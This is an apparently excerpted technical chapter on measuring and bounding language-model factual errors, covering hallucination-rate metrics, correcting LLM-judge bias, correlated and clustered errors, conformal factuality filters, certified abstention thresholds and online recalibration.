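AA-Omniscience is a widely quoted test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer without tools and are instructed to abstain unless they are confident. The benchmark's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partially correct answers and questions not attempted. Because this total excludes correct answers, the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer,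 not how often its answers are wrong.

A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of all questions on which it hallucinates. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, attempted 93.4% of the questions, answered 67.2% of all questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it hallucinated on 23.8% of all questions.

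| Incorrect answers as a share of | Calculation | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 23.8 / 100 | 24% |
| Questions it answered | 23.8 / 93.4 | 25% |
| Questions it didn't get right (the hallucination rate) | 23.8 / 32.8 | 73% |

Someone who read the 72.6% as the share of answers that are wrong would think the model almost three times less reliable than it is. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the current, harder set of questions correctly and had a net score of 67 (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect), so it answered about 12% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was roughly 57%, but only 12% or 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

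The hallucination rate can also make two models look very different when their answers are about equally reliable. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku got 16%. These figures imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it abstained far more often.

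A model that gets few questions right can have a low hallucination rate even when its answers are very unreliable. If it gets 5% of questions right, gets 7.6% wrong and abstains on the rest, its hallucination rate is 8%, but 60% of the answers it gives are wrong.

The hallucination rate is still useful for choosing a model that abstains when it lacks the answer and passes the question to a search tool. But it doesn't measure residual error, even for a system whose check is whether the model answers or abstains.

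### Correcting for mistakes by the grader

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models on a benchmark of 6,000 questions, so they used a Gemini model to grade the answers. Many audits also use a model as the grader to save money. But the measured error rate is biased if the grader misses errors or marks right answers as wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let e be the true share of wrong answers in the sample, s the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as wrong, and g the share of right answers that it marks as wrong. The grader then marks a share w = es + (1 − e)g as wrong. Solving for e gives

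e = (w − g) / (s − g)

Suppose a model grades 2,000 accepted answers and marks 8% as wrong. On answers that people have also graded, the model catches 70% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 2% of the right ones. The corrected error rate is (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or 8.8%.

In this example the uncorrected figure is slightly too low. If the model had marked only 3% of answers as wrong, the corrected rate would be 1.5%, half the uncorrected figure. This grader overstates the error rate when the true rate is below about 6%, because the right answers it flags then outnumber the wrong ones it misses. A good checker leaves few errors, so many of the errors a model grader reports can be false alarms.

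The correction adds uncertainty because s and g are estimates too. Suppose people graded 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones to measure s and g. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% interval for the error rate of about 5% to 12%. Most of that width comes from the estimate of g. If the model graded a million accepted answers instead of 2,000, the interval would narrow only from about ±3.6 percentage points to ±3.1.

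For a single audit, it may be better to have people grade the answers without a model. If they graded 300 randomly chosen accepted answers, the interval would extend about 3.2 points either side of the estimate, with no correction needed. Using a model saves work mainly when the operator can reuse the same s and g for many audits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing them for a different generator assumes that the grader behaves the same way on that generator's answers, a condition the 2026 paper calls judge invariance.

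The correction also becomes unreliable when the grader flags right answers almost as often as wrong ones. If it flags 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a change of one percentage point in the overall share flagged moves the corrected error rate by ten points.

The formula also gives a negative error rate when w is lower than g. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reports by different reviewers of a paper overlapped. Its grader wrongly flagged 3 of 94 pairs that didn't match, so the study set the estimate to zero whenever the grader flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. This is sensible, but an estimate of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. The correction can't be used for the coffee agent, because a gate that never flags anything has s = 0 and g = 0, and the formula then divides zero by zero.

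### When the grader shares the checker's mistakes

An audit with a model grader can badly understate the remaining error if the grader misses the same mistakes as the checker. Models often accept the same wrong answers, as Iyengar found on MATH-500.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 wrong answers. Of these, 200 rest on a misreading that both the checker and the grader always miss. Each catches 95% of the remaining 800, independently of the other. The checker lets through all 200 misreadings and 40 of the remaining errors. If it also accepts 2,160 right answers, then 240 of the 2,400 accepted answers are wrong, a residual error of 10%.

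The grader then checks the 2,400 accepted answers. It catches 38 of the 40 ordinary errors and none of the misreadings, so if it flags no correct answers, the measured error rate is 1.6%. The usual correction is to divide this by the grader's catch rate on all 1,000 wrong answers, which is 76%. That gives 2.1%, still only about a fifth of the true rate.

The correction fails because the checker has already removed most of the errors that the grader can catch. Among the 240 wrong answers that passed, the grader catches only 16%. Using that rate gives the correct figure of 10%. The operator therefore has to measure s on wrong answers that the checker accepted, and has to find enough of them first. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction partly because it stays unbiased when the calibration answers and the audited ones come from different distributions. That holds if only the share of wrong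 answers differs, but not if the audited answers contain a different kind of error that the grader is worse at catching.

In the extreme case, the grader is the checker itself, run again with the same prompt and no randomness. It would approve everything it approved before, so the audit would show no errors, however many there were.

Adding more model graders may not help much. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, because they made the same mistakes on the same items. People also make mistakes, but theirs are less likely to match the checker's, so they are better graders for this purpose. Having two people grade part of the sample separately shows how often they disagree, but not how often both are wrong.

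### Errors that come in groups

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that graded answers are independent. But if 50 answers rely on the same out-of-date refund page, they may all be wrong for the same reason, and grading all 50 provides little more evidence than grading one. The same can happen with answers from one conversation or claims in one report.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one error in a group makes the others no more likely, and 1 if the answers in a group are always all right or all wrong. For groups of m answers, the effective sample size is

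n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 answers in 100 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the sample carries about as much information as 270 independent answers. If the graders find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.1%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent answers. The audit therefore doesn't quite show that the error rate is below 1%.

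Real correlations can be higher than 0.3. Xin had a small Qwen model answer each of 24,998 mathematics questions eight times, and measured how often a simple program misjudged the answers. The program's mistakes on the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts gave only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was about 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers with units, since the program's mistakes depended heavily on how an answer was written. Some of the overall correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions, but an audit's effective sample shrinks whatever the cause.

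The best remedy is to spread the sample over more groups. With the same correlation, 1,000 answers in 500 groups of two give about as much precision as 770 independent answers, and one answer from each of 1,000 groups gives the precision of the full 1,000.

If the auditor can't avoid groups, the analysis should treat each group as a unit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this for its 82 papers with a cluster bootstrap. It drew 82 papers at random from the set, allowing repeats, recalculated the result, and repeated the process 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. This method doesn't work for an audit that found no errors, because every redrawn sample has no errors either and the interval comes out as exactly zero.

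An audit that finds no errors can't be used to estimate ρ. The auditor can take a value from earlier audits, or make the most cautious assumption and count each group as a single result. If 100 randomly chosen groups of ten answers contain no errors, then at most 3.0% of all groups contain an error, with 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the share of wrong answers, which would reach 3.0% only if every answer in those groups were wrong.

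## Guarantees that hold on average

An audit measures how much error a checker leaves once its threshold is set. Operators can also use graded answers to choose a threshold that limits how often later answers will be wrong. The limit holds on average over questions like the graded ones, so it is weaker than a sound checker's guarantee. But operators don't have to translate the questions into a formal language, and the limit holds even if the checker's scores are poor.

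### Setting a threshold from 99 questions

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this idea to long answers. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes doubtful claims instead of rejecting the whole answer. Suppose an operator wants at most 10% of answers to contain a false claim and has 99 calibration questions. The method works like this:

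1. Run the system on the 99 questions and split each answer into claims.
2. Score each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true.
3. Have people mark each claim as true or false.
4. For each question, find the smallest threshold that removes every false claim. The system will keep only claims that score above the threshold, so this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if every claim is true.
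5. Put the 99 thresholds in order and choose the 90th smallest.
6. For each new question, delete every claim that doesn't score above the chosen threshold, and join the rest into an answer.

Suppose an answer has four claims that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the one that scores 0.6 is false. The threshold for this question is 0.6, which also removes the true claim that scores 0.2. If the only false claim were the one that scores 0.9, the threshold would be 0.9, which removes all four. Poor scores therefore cause more true claims to be removed, but they don't weaken the guarantee.

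With n calibration questions and a target error rate of α, the position in the ordered list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The proof compares the new question's threshold with those of the 99 calibration questions. This threshold is the smallest that would remove all the new question's false claims, and nobody knows what it is. If all 100 questions are exchangeable, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 thresholds. (This assumes that no two thresholds are equal, which we can ensure by adding tiny random amounts to the scores.) So there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. If it is, at most 89 calibration thresholds are below it, so the chosen threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration threshold, is above it and removes every false claim. In the other 10% of cases, the chosen threshold is too low and at least one false claim gets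 through.

The proof works for any model, any subject and scores of any quality, but it needs enough questions. For a 1% target, an operator with 99 questions has to use the highest of the 99 thresholds. With fewer than 99, the required position is past the end of the list, and the proof supports only a threshold that deletes everything.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. By chance, a set may contain unusually easy questions and give a threshold that is too low. If the operator draws the questions independently, about 6% of sets of 99 give a threshold that leaves fewer than 85% of future answers free of false claims. With 999 questions, this would almost never happen.

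### The original results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three sets: requests for biographies, questions people typed into Google, and competition mathematics. They did their own labeling of the claims because they found many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. To score a claim, they generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many included the claim.

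Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims. Deleting around half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. On the Google questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without false claims from 78% to 93%. On the mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised it from roughly 75% to roughly 90%. In a biography of a Canadian journalist, the filter deleted his date of birth and a claim about three award nominations, but kept the account of his newspaper career.

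The researchers also split each set in half at random 1,000 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average result matched the target closely, but individual results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which isn't surprising with only 25 questions in each half.

### What a 90% guarantee leaves open

Suppose a system's answers are free of false claims 98% of the time on five sixths of the questions, but only 50% of the time on the harder remaining sixth. The average is 90%, so the system meets its target, but someone who asks only the harder questions gets a false claim half the time.

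An empty answer has no false claims, so it counts as correct. If the filter empties 60 of every 100 answers and leaves a false claim in 10 of the others, the system meets the 10% target. But users see only the 40 answers that aren't empty, and 25% of those contain a false claim.

A claim counts as "correct" if the graders who labeled the calibration data would mark it correct. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct and claims they couldn't verify as wrong, but other graders could reasonably do the opposite. Graders also make mistakes. If they would overlook the false claims in 5% of the filtered answers, the guarantee limits the share of answers with a false claim to 15% instead of 10%.

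Finally, the guarantee covers only the claims that the filter keeps. In the dose example, the filter could delete a low-scoring claim about kidney disease and keep the usual limit of 60 mg. The remaining answer would be true, but more misleading than the original. A model must then join the remaining claims into readable text, and the proof assumes that this model adds and removes nothing.

### Testing the guarantee under worse conditions

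In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on systems that receive a reference text with each question. They used larger samples of the same three kinds of question and counted empty answers separately. At strict targets, the filter emptied many answers and kept few of the true claims.

Larger models didn't reliably give better scores. On the biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat much larger language models. By the study's own estimates, it used about a thirtieth as much computing per call as a 20-billion-parameter model.

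The researchers then broke the assumption that calibration questions resemble live ones. They set the threshold using Mohri and Hashimoto's marked GPT-4 answers and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially when the target was strict or the questions were mathematical. Some ways of scoring claims still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they behaved differently with two other models. The kinds of question were the same throughout, so an operator who replaces the generator should calibrate again even if the questions haven't changed.

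In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. They used only false claims that a model rated as ones it might have written. The more false claims they inserted, the further the results fell below the target.

The researchers tried to prepare for such claims by adding some to the calibration answers. They had replaced 25% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. When they replaced only 10% in the calibration answers, the results stayed far below the target. Replacing 25% or more brought the results back up to about the target but left far more answers empty. An operator wouldn't know the right percentage in advance.

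### Guarantees for particular kinds of question

We might want a guarantee for each question instead of an average. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) note in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that this is impossible without further assumptions. The calibration set will rarely contain the question being asked, so we can't use it to measure how the system does on that question.

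An operator can get a guarantee for each of a few known kinds of question by calibrating on each kind separately. With a 10% target, calibration needs at least nine marked questions of each kind to produce any threshold, and many more to produce a stable one. The system also has to recognise which kind of question it has received.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no categories. The method splits the calibration questions into two parts. It uses the first part to train a small neural network to predict from a question's text how strict the threshold should be. On the second part, it divides each claim's score by that prediction and then calibrates as usual. Because the network is fixed before calibration begins, the argument from ranks still applies,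 and the average guarantee holds however bad the predictions are.

The method was tested on 300 answers about each of eight subjects, with a target of 80% of answers free of false claims. For Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, a single threshold made 65% of answers about artworks and 88% of answers about films free of false claims. With the adaptive method, every subject was between 78% and 81%, and the average distance from the target fell from 6.45 percentage points to 0.85. The proof covers only the overall average, so the improvement within subjects is an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

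The adaptive method spread the errors more evenly but didn't make the answers more informative, since both methods deleted about 81% of the true claims. GPT-4o marked the claims as true or false, so its mistakes affect all of these figures.

Ye and colleagues let the threshold vary with chosen features of the question, such as its estimated difficulty. Their guarantee covers the overall average and averages that give extra weight to some questions, provided the features can express those weights. In a simulation with a 90% target and ten difficulty levels, a single threshold reached 57% on its worst level, while their method reached 89%.

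Unlike conformal factuality, Ye and colleagues' system returns a set of sampled answers and guarantees that at least one of them is right. In the simulation, the sets averaged about 16 answers, and a user would still have to find a right one. The sets were much smaller on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. With a 70% target and about one answer per question, the success rate on the harder of two groups rose from 49% to 69%.

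### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a solution that contains two expressions for the slope of a line and then an equation setting them equal. The ordinary filter deletes one of the expressions but keeps the equation that uses it.

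Their method uses GPT-4o to map which claims depend on which others. When the filter deletes a claim, it also deletes every claim that depends on it. The researchers then calibrate as before, but an answer counts as correct only if every remaining step follows from the earlier steps, the question or accepted facts. On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered solutions met this standard, and the filter kept about 80% of the claims.

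A faulty map doesn't invalidate the guarantee if people judge the filtered solutions directly, but it can make the filter delete more than necessary. GPT-4o had trouble mapping long solutions, and its maps of biographies made no sense because the facts in a biography mostly don't depend on one another.

At the 10% error target, only 64% of the error-free solutions included a correct final answer. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also had the model fill in the gaps in the filtered solutions. This lowered the error rate from 28% to 11%, or to 17% when they started from the ordinary filter's output. The completed solutions contain new text, so the guarantee no longer covers them.

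In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) select whole answers instead of cutting claims out. In their experiments, the model wrote 20 answers to each question. They multiplied the scores of each answer's claims and discarded the answer if the product was below a calibrated threshold. The system then chose at random among the remaining answers and an explicit abstention, which counted as correct.

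At strict targets on mathematics, this gave complete, correct solutions far more often than deleting claims did. On biographies, the method met its overall target, but the share of answers free of false claims fell slightly once the researchers left out abstentions. A system can meet an average target by abstaining more often on questions it can't answer, even if the answers it gives are no more reliable.

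### Limiting the error among answers the system gives

Users who receive an answer need a limit on residual error, which leaves out the questions on which the system abstained. An operator can get one by choosing a threshold on one set of graded questions and certifying it on another:

1. On the first set, try many thresholds and choose one that lets through plenty of answers with an error rate comfortably below the target.
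2. Fix the threshold.
3. Run the system on the second set and grade the answers that pass.
4. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson limit, and use the threshold only if the limit is no higher than the target.

With a 5% target, 95% confidence and 300 passing answers, the operator can certify the threshold if at most eight are wrong. The 95% confidence means that, in at least 95% of draws of the second set, the procedure either certifies a threshold that meets the target or certifies none.

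If the threshold fails, the operator can't simply try others on the same questions, because one might pass by luck. One solution is to list the candidate thresholds in advance and require higher confidence for each. With 20 candidates, each needs 99.75% confidence to keep 95% confidence across the whole search. Even a sample with no errors must then contain 117 passing answers, instead of 59 for a single threshold.

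Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested seven open models on TriviaQA. The system measured how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning and abstained when they differed too much. The researchers split the questions into calibration and test halves in 100 different ways. The shares in the table are averages over the splits in which they could certify a threshold.

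| Model | Wrong before the check | Questions answered, 5% target | Failures to certify 5%, out of 100 | Questions answered, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 67% | 0 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | nearly 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 57% | 0 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% |
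| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |

Halving the target error rate from 10% to 5% made most models abstain on many more questions. Qwen2.5 14B was already below 10% before the check, so it could answer almost every question at that target, but it had to abstain on 38% of them to reach 5%. The number of questions a model can answer also depends on how well disagreement among its samples separates right answers from wrong ones. This is probably why Llama could answer more questions than Qwen2.5 14B at the 5% target, even though it made more errors before the check.

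These results don't have the full guarantee that the paper proves. The proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at a higher confidence level. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the calibration set as a threshold, without raising the confidence level. They justify this with a method that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that method has to stop at the first threshold that fails, and their published procedure continues past it.

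As a result, some thresholds may have passed by chance. Vicuna 7B got a certificate for the 5% target in only one of the 100 divisions, and its error rate on the test half was 5.7%. On a set of common-sense questions, Vicuna 13B got certificates in 14 divisions, with an average test error of 5.5%. In all the other cases, the average test error was below the target.

These results also depend on how answers were labeled. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if a program scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher, so a wrong answer with similar wording could have been marked correct.

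### Questions that have no answer

A limit on wrong answers may not be enough if users also ask questions that have no definite answer or rest on a false premise. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that models with 2 to 14 billion parameters were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones they got wrong. A classifier that used the models' internal activations was much better than confidence at telling the two kinds of question apart.

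Wagner therefore used two thresholds, one for whether the question had an answer and one for confidence in the answer given. The system could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of its wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions and used another to certify with 90% confidence that both limits held.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the test contained only 16 correct answers. The two thresholds kept 12 of them (75%), while a single confidence threshold kept 5 (31%). When Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 random divisions of the data, it produced a certificate in 68 of them.

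The 50% limit applies to the false acceptance rate, not residual error. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly. If the system released 75% of its right answers and the full 50% of its wrong ones, about 48% of the released answers to these questions would be wrong. Wagner could not certify a stricter limit, partly because each certification set had only about 20 wrong answers.

False premises in real questions were harder to detect. Wagner used 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false premise. For four of the five models, the system could certify that it would answer at most 15% of the false-premise questions, but it then answered only 9% to 25% of the other questions.

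### When the questions change

Conformal factuality and certified thresholds both assume that live questions resemble the calibration questions. In the example with a 90% average, a sixth of the questions were hard and the system succeeded on half of those. If hard questions grow to half of the total, the average falls to 74%, even though the system does as well on each kind as before. The average can also fall if the operator changes the model, the prompt or the number of retries, because the answers no longer resemble the calibration answers.

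If only the mix of questions has changed, the operator may be able to correct for it by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, a method cited by Rubashevskii and colleagues. This wouldn't help with a new fare class that no calibration question covers.

A hostile user can get false claims much more often than the average. Someone who asks only the hard kind of question gets a false claim half the time, and someone who finds a question with a high-scoring false claim can repeat that question and get the false claim every time. The average guarantee doesn't cover either case, because these questions are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

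A sound checker's guarantee holds for every input, not just on average. After 20 rounds, Freivalds' test passes a wrong matrix product with probability at most one in a million, no matter who chooses the matrices. But if a model first has to translate each question into a formal statement, hostile or unfamiliar questions can make its translations less accurate, and no proof limits those errors.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

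An operator can also keep adjusting the threshold as the system runs, which is called online recalibration. Suppose the target is again that at most 10% of answers contain a false claim, and someone grades each answer soon after the system releases it. The operator raises the threshold by 0.009 if the answer contains a false claim and lowers it by 0.001 otherwise. The threshold stays level on average when one answer in ten contains a false claim.

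This rule limits the long-run error without assuming that the questions are exchangeable, so the limit holds even if a hostile user chooses every question. After T answers, E of which contain a false claim, the threshold has changed by 0.009E − 0.001(T − E), or 0.01E − 0.001T. It can't rise above 1.009, because at 1 the system deletes every claim and can't make another error. If it starts at 0.5, then 0.01E − 0.001T is at most 0.509, so E is at most 0.1T + 50.9. The first 1,000 answers can therefore include at most 150 with a false claim, and the first 10,000 at most 1,050, which is 10.5%.

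The limit applies only to the long run. A hostile user could ask 500 easy questions, which would lower the threshold from 0.5 to zero, and then ask questions that produce high-scoring false claims. The system could give more than 100 wrong answers in a row before the threshold rose enough to remove those claims. Larger adjustments would shorten the run but make the threshold swing more in ordinary use. Empty answers still count as correct, so the system can also meet the limit by withholding almost everything.

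Online recalibration depends on feedback that many systems don't get. If the refund chatbot's operator relies on complaints and customers report only half of the wrong answers, the rule will hold reported errors near 10% while the true rate is near 20%. Grading a random sample avoids this bias, but the threshold adjusts more slowly. If people grade one answer in 20, the system gives about 20 times as many answers before it adapts to a change. If nobody can check a prediction for a year, the feedback comes too late to protect users who ask in the meantime.
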